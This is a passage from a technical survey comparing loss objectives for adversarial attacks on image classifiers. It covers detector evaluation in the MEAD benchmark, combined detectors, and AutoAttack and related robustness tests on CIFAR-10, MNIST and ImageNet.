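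They considered four ways of choosing each step of the attack: the gradient of cross-entropy, the sign of that gradient, the gradient of the target class's logit, and the gradient of the margin between the target and the next most likely class. Their theoretical analysis follows an image through three stages. At first the classifier gives some other class a probability of at least 0.9. Then no class reaches 0.9, and finally the target class does. To illustrate the stages, they attacked a ResNet-50 for 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images. The classifier gave most of the images the target label, and the average confidence was above 0.9.

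The logit gradients show what happens at the two ends. In this example the first class is true and the second is the target, and positive numbers mean that the attack raises the logit:

| Objective | Start, (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | End, (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | (−0.98, 0.985, −0.005) | (−0.04, 0.05, −0.01) |
| Targeted margin | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Target logit alone | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
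| Untargeted cross-entropy | (−0.02, 0.015, 0.005) | (−0.96, 0.95, 0.01) |

Targeted cross-entropy lowers the current class and raises the target at the same time, whereas the single-logit objective only raises the target. Ozbulak and colleagues give this as the reason cross-entropy starts faster. Its gradient is strongest at the start, shrinks as the target gains probability, and approaches zero once the classifier is confident in the target. An attacker who wants a very confident mistake, for example one that survives image compression, may therefore do better with a logit objective.

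The same analysis gives no reason to expect the margin loss to be slow, because its gradient at the start is practically the same as that of targeted cross-entropy. This fits the experimental finding that the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack is not much slower than the others, despite the attack's reputation for being slow. Much of the attack's running time probably comes from the rest of its procedure, such as the repeated searches for a suitable constant.

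None of this carries over directly to MEAD, where attacks are untargeted. Unlike targeted cross-entropy, untargeted cross-entropy has a tiny gradient while the classifier is confident and correct, and the gradient grows as the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy is therefore fast at the start of targeted attacks that use the size of the gradient, but an untargeted cross-entropy attack on a confident classifier is most likely to stall at the start.

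Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the iterative fast gradient sign attack, their name for BIM, needed the most iterations at equal perturbation, despite its reputation for speed. This finding is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for using the sign if the total perturbation is measured by something like the L2 norm, which grows with every pixel changed.

For a linear objective, a signed step is inefficient under an L2 limit but optimal under an L∞ limit. Suppose four pixels have gradients (9, 1, 1, 1). With an L2 budget of 1, a step along the gradient raises the objective by about 9.2. A signed step moves every pixel by 0.5 and raises it by only 6, because it changes the three pixels with small gradients as much as the one with a large gradient. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the signed step still raises the objective by 6, but a step along the gradient must shrink until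 its largest change is 0.5, and it then raises the objective by only about 4.7. The slow result for BIM is therefore not evidence against using signed steps in an L∞ test.

### When the images also have to pass a detector

A system with a detector fails only if an adversarial image both fools the classifier and escapes detection. The best attack objective for fooling the classifier is not always the best for escaping detection.

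Detectors usually give each image a score for how suspicious it looks, and the system rejects images that score above a threshold that the operator chooses. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has 50%.

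Feature squeezing is a detector that simplifies the image, for instance by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes. Under L1 with a budget of 40, Granese and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.0% on images made with cross-entropy, the objective that fooled the classifier most often, but only 71.4% on images made with the Gini objective.

The likely reason is that the two attacks stop at different points. The cross-entropy attack continues after the label has changed, so the classifier ends up confident in the wrong class. If squeezing then removes enough of the perturbation, the prediction returns to the correct class. If it moves from (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), for example, the absolute changes total 1.78. An image from the Gini attack might start at (0.47, 0.49, 0.04), and moving from there to the same final prediction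 gives a total of 0.86. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from those that squeezing causes in clean images.

Another detector, LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), gave the opposite result and detected Gini images most easily. LID uses the distances between an image's hidden-layer activations and those of its nearest neighbours among other images. A plausible explanation is that images near a decision boundary lie between the clusters that the classes form in the hidden layers, where their neighbours are unusually far away. Cross-entropy moves an image further, into the wrong class's cluster, where its distances to its neighbours are more typical. So no ranking of objectives by how well they avoid detection holds for all detectors.

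Suppose a detector's threshold is set so that it catches 98% of the cross-entropy images that fool the classifier but only half of the Gini impurity images that do. Out of 100 images, the cross-entropy attack fools the classifier on 95, and about two of those get past the detector. The Gini impurity attack fools the classifier on 70, and 35 of those get past the detector. Someone who picked the objective by success rate alone would test with cross-entropy and conclude that the system is nearly safe.

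The detection figures need some care because MEAD scores only the attacks that fooled the classifier. Excluding failed attacks makes sense, since they do no damage, but it means the detector is tested on a different set of images for each objective. Gini impurity's set leaves out the 30% of images on which it failed, and these may differ from the rest in ways that affect detection. If the success rates refer to the same test images, at least 65% of them fooled the classifier under both cross-entropy and Gini impurity. Comparing AUROC on those images alone would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

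Nor did any of the attacks target the detector. All four objectives depend only on the classifier, so any success against the detector is a side effect. An attacker who knows the detector could instead maximise

$$L(x') - \lambda\, s(x'),$$

where $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much avoiding detection matters. MEAD's results therefore can't show that a detector is secure, even one that catches every image.

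### Counting only complete detection

MEAD's main measure applies the per-image worst case to detection. It groups all successful attacks on an image at a given norm and budget, and counts the image as detected only if the detector flags all of them. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector and only has to try several attacks.

This makes the AUROC stricter than usual, and guessing no longer scores 50%. If a detector assigns random, independent scores to $n$ attacked versions of an image, the lowest of them exceeds a clean image's score with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 20% for four attacks and about 7% for 13. Real scores for versions of the same image are correlated, so a useless detector's AUROC lies somewhere between these figures and 50%.

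Success and detection are linked. Summing the success rates on CIFAR-10 gives an average of about 1.3 successful L1 attacks per image at a budget of 5 and 2.8 at a budget of 40. A larger budget usually makes each perturbation easier to see, but it also gives the detector more images to detect.

### Combining one detector per objective

In a follow-up paper, Granese and colleagues proposed a defence against this kind of test. They trained four small detectors, one for each objective, each on clean images and PGD images made with its objective. Each detector has three layers of 256 units and takes only the classifier's logits as input.

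On their own, these detectors often failed on images from attacks that used another objective. When PGD maximised Fisher–Rao distance with an L1 budget of 40, the detector trained on Gini images caught none of the adversarial images. This would be expected if it had learned to detect evenly spread predictions, because Fisher–Rao attacks tend to produce confident mistakes. Against FGSM with the same objective and an L∞ budget of 0.5, the cross-entropy detector did worst, and the KL and Fisher–Rao detectors also performed poorly.

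The combined detector looks for a probability $q$ that an image is adversarial which is never too far from any of the four individual probabilities $q_k$:

$$\min_q \max_k \; \text{KL}(q_k \,\|\, q)$$

Here, KL divergence compares the yes-or-no predictions of two detectors, not two predictions of the classifier. Granese and colleagues prove that the solution is a weighted average of the $q_k$, with weights that maximise the mutual information between the choice of detector and its output. They compute new weights for each image with a numerical optimiser.

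With only two possible outcomes, there is a simpler way to see what the method does. The divergence is a convex function of $q_k$, so the maximum always occurs at the lowest or the highest of the four probabilities. Call these $a$ and $b$. Setting their divergences equal gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{h(a)-h(b)}{b-a}, \qquad h(a) = -a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a).$$

The two middle probabilities have no influence on the combined probability. Suppose three detectors give a probability of 0.02 and the fourth gives 0.99. The combined probability is 0.51, while a plain average would be 0.26. One detector that recognises an attack can therefore raise the combined probability substantially even if the other three never learned to recognise it. However, a single false alarm on a clean image raises that image's score just as much.

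Granese and colleagues compared the method with NSS, a detector based on the statistics of natural images that had been the best supervised detector in MEAD. These are some of the AUROC values on CIFAR-10, using the worst case over all attacks in each group:

| Attacks | Budget | Number of attacks | NSS | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 5 | 4 | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| PGD, L1 | 40 | 4 | 76.1% | 92.1% |
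| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞ | 0.03125 | 12 | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞ | 0.0625 | 12 | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| The same plus Square Attack | 0.125 | 13 | 9.4% | 88.9% |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞ | 0.25 | 12 | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| The same plus Carlini–Wagner | 0.3125 | 13 | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞ | 0.5 | 12 | 82.5% | 94.6% |

The combined detector had a higher AUROC than NSS for PGD at every L1 and L2 budget. Under L∞ the results were mixed, and NSS was slightly better at three of the four budgets where the tests contained only gradient-based attacks with the four objectives.

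Granese and colleagues emphasise the largest gain, 79.5 percentage points, which occurred with 13 simultaneous attacks. The number of attacks can hardly be the cause, because with 12 attacks NSS scored 96.0% at the next smaller budget and 97.3% at the next larger one. The likely cause is the one added attack, Square Attack, which tries random perturbations without using gradients and doesn't vary with the four objectives. On CIFAR-10, a different search method therefore seems to have hurt NSS far more than the variety of objectives did.

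The results differed on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Without Square Attack, the AUROC of NSS fell from 88.9% at an L∞ budget of 0.0625 to 51.6% at 0.25, while the combined detector scored 89.1% and 92.3% at the same budgets. NSS was trained on PGD images with a budget of 0.0625, so the mismatch in budget may account for much of this drop.

A detector with a high AUROC can still reject too many clean images to be practical. To catch 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at an L1 budget of 40, the combined detector has to reject 26.4% of clean images, and NSS has to reject 67.3%.

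The method can include other detectors without retraining the existing ones, as long as each outputs a probability. Granese and colleagues added NSS as a fifth detector and tested this version in the cases where their original combination had lost. It improved on the original in all of them and beat NSS alone in most. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) extends the approach with an upper bound on the detection error when the assumptions behind the optimal combination don't hold. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN again showed higher and more consistent detection than existing methods, including when those assumptions didn't hold.

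## Testing an adversarially trained classifier on different datasets

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of objectives on adversarially trained classifiers. They tested T-MIFPE, their rescaled version of cross-entropy, against the alternatives, and report that only the objective changed between runs. Each run used PGD with momentum for 100 steps, started from the same random seed, and kept the strongest adversarial example it found. The step size began at about twice the perturbation budget and fell to zero along a cosine curve.

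The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for a selection of their networks. The L∞ budgets are the usual ones for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 8/255 for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, and AutoAttack used at least 4,900 steps.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
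|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uncovering limits | 99.26 | 96.55 | 96.64 | 96.71 | 96.51 | 96.31 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.48 | 93.69 | 93.88 | 94.49 | 93.62 | 92.71 |
| MNIST | MMA training | 98.95 | 95.09 | 95.33 | 95.59 | 94.80 | 91.40 |
| MNIST | Fast adversarial training | 98.50 | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.59 | 82.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncovering limits | 89.48 | 65.59 | 63.62 | 63.82 | 62.94 | 62.76 |
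| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.25 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMA training | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | YOPO | 87.20 | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast adversarial training | 83.34 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
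| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.38 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.28 | 28.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Progressive hardening | 62.82 | 26.18 | 26.69 | 27.26 | 25.16 | 24.57 |
| ImageNet | Robustness library | 62.56 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.08 | 29.22 |
| ImageNet | Transfer better | 52.92 | 29.30 | 27.14 | 27.40 | 25.72 | unclear |

On these MNIST networks, cross-entropy is stronger than the margin by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points. On most CIFAR-10 networks the margin is stronger, by 39 points on the neural level sets network and by 0.8 to 2.7 points on the others. Cross-entropy is stronger on the networks trained with MMA, YOPO and fast adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each objective is stronger on some networks.

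T-MIFPE comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, using about a fiftieth of the steps. On MNIST, AutoAttack is ahead by 3.4 points on the MMA network and by 3.7 on the network trained with fast adversarial training.

### How far to trust these figures

The comparison comes from a preprint by the developers of T-MIFPE, and most of the networks date from before 2022. Its cross-entropy, margin and DLR figures seem to be reused from Yu and Xu. They match to the second decimal, although that earlier paper describes a linearly decreasing step size. If Yu and colleagues did reuse the figures, their comparison changes the step schedule as well as the objective. This probably matters little, because Yu and Xu found that adding their schedule lowered robust accuracy on the TRADES network for CIFAR-10 by only 0.01 to 0.08 points, depending on the objective.

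Some of the printed differences don't match the accuracies. In the MNIST row labelled "Robust optimization", the method of Mądry and colleagues, the table gives T-MIFPE an advantage of 0.19 points over cross-entropy. But accuracy is 93.07% under T-MIFPE and 93.06% under cross-entropy, so T-MIFPE is 0.01 points behind. The row's clean accuracy (99.35%) and AutoAttack accuracy (90.85%) are those of the neural level sets network for MNIST. Croce and Hein measured 98.53% and 88.50% on the network of Mądry and colleagues. It would be safer to recompute the differences and leave this row out.

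The last ImageNet row has a similar problem. Both papers report an AutoAttack accuracy of 18.95%, almost seven points below T-MIFPE's. A CIFAR-100 network has the same figure, so this is probably a copying error.

Croce and Hein's tests independently check the three older objectives. They ran PGD with momentum for 100 steps, with five restarts and a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget. On the TRADES network for CIFAR-10, they measured an accuracy of 55.21% with cross-entropy, 54.03% with the margin and 54.16% with DLR, all within 0.1 points of the figures in the table. On the TRADES network for MNIST, they found cross-entropy slightly stronger than the margin, at 93.80% against 94.04%. That difference is only 24 of 10,000 test images, but both papers found cross-entropy stronger on this network.

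In their larger sample, the exceptions on CIFAR-10 look more common. Of the 25 networks they tested at 8/255, the margin was stronger on 16 and cross-entropy on nine. Those nine include the network of Mądry and colleagues and three trained with methods designed to make adversarial training need less computation (YOPO, "free" and fast adversarial training). Cross-entropy may therefore do relatively well against plain adversarial training, but with so few networks this is only a guess.

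*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the margin is the most reliable single objective on average but is sometimes weaker than cross-entropy. Its tests started PGD from the clean image, so the random start doesn't seem to cause the pattern.

### The margin usually beats DLR, but its failures are worse

DLR is weaker than the margin in every row of Yu and colleagues' table, including those not shown here. This seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's averages for PGD over 43 networks, where the two objectives were practically tied.

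The individual results resolve the conflict by showing that a few large wins for DLR cancelled many small losses. With the same PGD settings, the margin was stronger on 37 of the 43 networks, usually by less than 1.5 points. DLR was stronger on only five, but by 17 points on one of them. Those five include the adversarial interpolation network, whose gradients are imbalanced. The margin is usually slightly better on a network without such problems, but DLR offers some protection when the tester doesn't know what is wrong with the gradients.

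### What AutoAttack finds on MNIST

Croce and Hein report the robust accuracy for each of AutoAttack's four components. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
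|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 93.60 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 | 92.81 |
| MNIST, MMA training | 94.58 | 94.62 | 95.37 | 91.42 | 91.40 |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.68 | 86.34 | 88.28 | 83.07 | 82.93 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 |
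| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |

Square Attack finds nearly all the extra errors on MNIST. It lowers the MMA network's accuracy to 91.42% alone, and adding the other three AutoAttack components lowers it by only another 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack is the weakest of the four, and the targeted DLR attack finds almost all the errors. The CIFAR-10 MMA network in this table is smaller than the one Yu and colleagues tested, but AutoAttack has a similarly large lead on both. Most of that lead comes from targeting particular classes, since untargeted APGD with DLR left the smaller network with 50.26% accuracy.

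Square Attack also needs an objective to decide which random changes to keep. Its advantage on MNIST therefore comes from how it searches, and changing the objective in PGD may not make PGD as strong as Square Attack.

However, gradient attacks can evidently find errors in these networks that a single run of 100 steps often misses. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at different wrong classes, to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.36%. If they attacked the same copy of the network as Croce and Hein, their attack was slightly stronger than all of AutoAttack.

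### The defence matters as well as the dataset

The two papers on MIFPE test five defences on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The differences below are the robust accuracy under the margin minus the robust accuracy under cross-entropy, in percentage points. A positive number means cross-entropy was stronger.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +0.19 | −1.27 |
| Uncovering limits | +0.09 | −1.97 |
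| MMA training | +0.24 | +0.97 |
| Fast adversarial training | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Neural level sets | −4.60 | −39.05 |

The ranking changes with the dataset only for the first two defences. Cross-entropy gives the stronger attack on both datasets against MMA and fast adversarial training, and the weaker attack on both against neural level sets. Using cross-entropy on MNIST and the margin on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor rule. The reversal for some defences needs an explanation.

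### Possible reasons for the reversal

Attacks on defended MNIST networks succeed on few images, which limits how much the results of two objectives can differ. On the TRADES network for MNIST, the cross-entropy attack causes errors on 5.79% of the test images and the margin attack on 5.60%, or about 3% fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 29.71% and 30.98%, or about 4% more errors with the margin attack. The relative differences are similar in size. The small number of errors therefore explains why the absolute differences on MNIST are small, but not why the cross-entropy attack is stronger on MNIST while the margin attack is stronger on CIFAR-10.

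The perturbation budget for MNIST is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10. This could explain the reversal if a larger budget favours cross-entropy, but the evidence for this is weak. Yu and colleagues also tested five CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is smaller than the L∞ budget of 8/255, since that allows an L2 change of up to 1.74. The differences between the two objectives were also smaller, at most 0.9 points, but the margin had no clear advantage, and cross-entropy was stronger on two of the five networks. Those tests changed the norm and the networks as well as the budget. A better test would attack one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and one MNIST network at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

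The number of classes can't explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, because both have ten. Datasets with more classes show no clear trend either. On CIFAR-100, the margin objective is stronger by 2.35 points on one network and weaker by 0.51 on another. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it is stronger by 2.16 points on one network and weaker by 0.08 on the other.

Rescaling the logits helps much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. T-MIFPE improves on cross-entropy by 0.04 to 0.29 points on the four MNIST networks in the main table, and by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the CIFAR-10 networks other than neural level sets. One possible explanation is that the MNIST networks' logits already had a suitable scale for cross-entropy, but this is conjecture because Yu and Xu plotted the gaps between the top two logits only for CIFAR-10 networks. Measuring the gaps on the MNIST networks would take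 one pass through the test set.

**Gradient masking.** When a random search beats gradient attacks, as Square Attack does on MNIST, the gradients are probably vanishing or pointing the attack in the wrong direction. This happens easily on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Suppose a network ignores pixel values below 0.25. Raising a black pixel to 0.3 could affect the prediction, but at 0.2 the pixel's gradient is zero, so PGD does not raise it further. A new random start might put the pixel at 0.28, where the gradient is useful.

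Restarts help more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On the MNIST network with fast adversarial training, five restarts of APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 86.68% to 84.74%. On its CIFAR-10 counterpart, they lowered it from 45.90% to 45.60%. This explains why both objectives miss errors on MNIST, but it doesn't by itself favour cross-entropy over the margin.

**Competition between wrong classes.** Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin is the sum of untargeted cross-entropy and cross-entropy targeted at the leading wrong class. With $p'_{\max}$ as that class's probability, rearranging their identity gives

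$$\underbrace{-\log p'_y}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}_{\text{margin}} \; - \; \log p'_{\max}.$$

An attack can therefore increase cross-entropy by raising the margin, but it can also do so without causing an error, by lowering the probability of the leading wrong class. Relatedly, Xie and colleagues argue that the gradient is hard to concentrate in one direction when it raises the scores of many wrong classes at once.

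This would hurt cross-entropy more on CIFAR-10 if its images tend to have several plausible wrong labels, while a handwritten digit usually resembles only one other. Croce and Hein's results give this some support. They ran APGD with the DLR loss in an untargeted version with five restarts and a targeted version with nine target classes. The targeted attack was stronger on all 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, but the untargeted one was stronger on six of nine MNIST networks. The choice of target class seems to matter more on CIFAR-10, and the starting point more on MNIST.

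The explanation doesn't fully account for the results on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The targeted attack gained 1.75 points, so wrong classes seem to compete there too, yet cross-entropy beat the margin. A direct test would group the images by the probability of the third-ranked class and compare the two objectives within each group.

### Neural level sets: 79% or 40%

The largest gap between objectives is on the neural level sets network for CIFAR-10. PGD with cross-entropy lowers its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12%, which would make it the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Yu and colleagues' table by more than ten points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin cuts that accuracy roughly in half, to 40.07%, and AutoAttack lowers it to 39.77%.

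This network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, which is why the attack works again when the logits are divided by a constant. In their full results, Croce and Hein ran cross-entropy attacks with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and with APGD, and every version left exactly 78.94% accuracy. Changing the step size had no effect because it was multiplying a zero gradient. A tester who sees the same accuracy at very different step sizes should therefore check for zero gradients.

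An attack with a usable gradient needs little computation. In one of Yu and Xu's tests, a single FGSM step with MIFPE lowered accuracy to 49.76%, while 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left it at 79.79%. The table's caption names TRADES as the network, but the accuracies fit neural level sets, and the captions of two neighbouring tables appear to have been swapped.

DLR is also unaffected by the scale of the logits, yet it leaves 45.10% accuracy, five points more than the margin. Its strength depends heavily on the step size. In Croce and Hein's tests of PGD without momentum, DLR left 57.45% with steps of a tenth of the budget and 44.62% with steps of twice the budget, while the margin stayed between 40.28% and 42.30%. One possible reason is that the runner-up and the third class are often nearly level, in which case most of each DLR step goes to separating the two. The targeted version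 of DLR left 41.16%.

The problem also occurs on MNIST. Yu and Xu measured the neural level sets network's accuracy there at 99.28% under the attack with cross-entropy, only 0.07 points below its clean accuracy, and at 94.68% under the attack with the margin. AutoAttack lowers it to 90.85%, again almost entirely through Square Attack. So the margin fixes the problem with the logits' scale, but the attack still misses the errors that gradient attacks tend to miss on MNIST.

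### Newer networks and untested objectives

Xie and colleagues tested more recent defences, using 29 of the top-ranked networks on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They report that their objective, the probability margin $p'_{\max} - p'_y$, consistently beats cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on these networks. The probability margin's gradient is a sum of the gradients of untargeted and targeted cross-entropy, weighted by $p'_y$ and $p'_{\max}$ respectively.

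The probability margin uses the softmax, so it has a weakness that the logit margin avoids. If the true class's probability rounds to 1 and the others to 0, the gradient of the probability margin is zero, as it is for cross-entropy. The probability margin should therefore also stall on the neural level sets network, and a tester should check the logits' scale before relying on it.

None of these comparisons includes KL divergence, Fisher–Rao distance or Gini impurity as an attack objective, so they can't show whether MEAD's ranking also holds for adversarially trained networks. There is reason to expect KL to do worse relative to cross-entropy when the clean prediction is uncertain. Suppose a network gives a clean image probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), where the first class is the true one, and the attack has changed them to (0.45, 0.42, 0.13). The cross-entropy gradient with respect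 to the logits is (−0.55, 0.42, 0.13), which raises class 2 more than class 3, and class 2 is close to overtaking class 1. The KL gradient is (−0.05, 0.02, 0.03), which raises class 3 more than class 2, even though class 3 is far behind.

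## Combining several objectives within a compute budget

A tester usually can't tell in advance which objective will find the most errors in a network, so it makes sense to use more than one. This takes more computation, nearly all of it for passing the image forward through the network and the gradient back. Each such gradient step takes about the same time whichever objective is used, so the number of steps per image is a fair measure of computation.

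### Pooling separate attacks

AutoAttack runs four complete attacks in a fixed order and pools their results:

1. APGD maximises cross-entropy in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD maximises the targeted version of DLR in nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. FAB, also in nine targeted runs of 100 steps, has no objective to maximise within the budget. It searches for its smallest change using a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and the target.
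4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve a loss, which in the public code is the margin.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool. An image that the first attack fools takes at most 100 gradient steps, while one that no attack fools takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is more?*, measured what each component adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are their results for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 and for a ResNet-18 whose defence relies on gradient masking:

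| Attacks run so far | WideResNet: success | Seconds | ResNet with masking: success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 | 64.3% | 22 |
| + targeted DLR | 32.2% | 556 | 75.6% | 193 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 | 75.6% | 359 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 | 86.5% | 672 |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the time and found no further errors. On the network with masked gradients, Square Attack added almost 11 percentage points. Melis and colleagues conclude that the first two attacks are enough for networks without gradient masking, but a tester often doesn't know whether a new defence masks its gradients.

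Four networks are also too few to dismiss FAB. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, FAB reduced accuracy to 31.19% and targeted DLR reduced it to 33.61%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%. On another network, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack alone reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Cross-entropy is often the weakest of the three gradient-based components on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein kept it partly because it did best against randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. Against those defences, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and used untargeted objectives.

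### Attacking several target classes in turn

The second component of AutoAttack itself combines several objectives, one for each target class. It ranks the wrong classes by their logits on the clean image and selects the top nine, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. For each selected class, it runs a separate attack that tries to raise that class's logit above the true class's.

Aiming attacks at specific classes can find errors that an untargeted margin attack misses. Suppose the runner-up, class 2, starts 3 logits behind the true class, and the perturbation budget only lets an attack bring it to within 0.5. Class 5 starts 4 logits behind, but an attack aimed at it could put it 0.2 ahead. The untargeted attack works on whichever wrong class has the highest logit, so it starts with class 2 and may never switch to class 5.

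A targeted attack can be stronger than an untargeted one even if it tries only a few of the wrong classes. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack tried only nine of the 999 wrong classes but reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted version.

Croce and Hein's targeted attack used 900 steps and their untargeted one 500, so some of the gain might come from the extra steps. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted DLR for 1,000 steps, in five restarts of 200, on what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network with MMA training. The network kept 50.19% accuracy under this attack, compared with 41.74% under Croce and Hein's targeted attack. On that network, at least, the choice of target classes matters far more than the number of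 steps.

### Switching objective during a run

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried to get most of this benefit from a single untargeted run. Their best version has four stages:

1. APGD computes its initial gradient with cross-entropy.
2. For a few steps, the attack finds the class that the network currently ranks tenth and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class.
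3. It stops doing this when the tenth-ranked classes settle down. The signal is a jump in the share of images in the batch that kept the same tenth class since the previous step.
4. It maximises ordinary untargeted DLR for the rest of the 100 steps.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the second stage as pushing the image away from the tenth class. Its objective is

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)/2},$$

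where $t$ is the tenth-ranked class. The numerator seems to reward a higher true-class logit, but on a correctly classified image the denominator reverses this. Suppose the top four logits are 6, 4, 3 and 2, with the true class first, and the tenth is −1. The gradient is then about −0.29 for the true class and the tenth class, +0.29 for the third and fourth, and zero for the runner-up. These steps therefore weaken the true class and bring less likely wrong classes closer before DLR takes over.

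The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. All the networks are WideResNets from one earlier study of adversarial training. "CE → DLR" means that the attack uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR after that, and "DLR → CE" reverses the order.

| Dataset, network | CE | DLR → CE | DLR | CE → DLR | CE → DLR, stabilised | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
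| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 70.28 | 69.55 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 73.48 | 72.88 | 71.61 | 71.01 | 70.74 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 44.06 | 43.01 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 48.12 | 47.19 | 43.92 | 43.14 | 42.88 | 42.70 |
| SVHN, 28-10 | 68.27 | 67.51 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet, 28-10 | 37.43 | 36.45 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

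On the first network, the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds, about seven times as long as the stabilised attack's 275. On the others, it took five to seven times as long. The stabilised attack closed 84% of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR on the first network and 68% on SVHN. With an L2 budget of 128/255, the attacks ranked in the same order on two CIFAR-10 networks, but the gaps were smaller.

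The untargeted attack saves less time when it needs restarts. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran it with five restarts on four other networks, the targeted attack took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long.

They suggest replacing untargeted DLR with their attack in the AutoAttack ensemble. But the standard version of AutoAttack already uses targeted DLR, and adding any of their untargeted attacks to the targeted one lowered accuracy by at most 0.20 points. The new attack is more useful as a lower-compute substitute for the targeted attack than as an addition to it.

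### Is cross-entropy really the better start?

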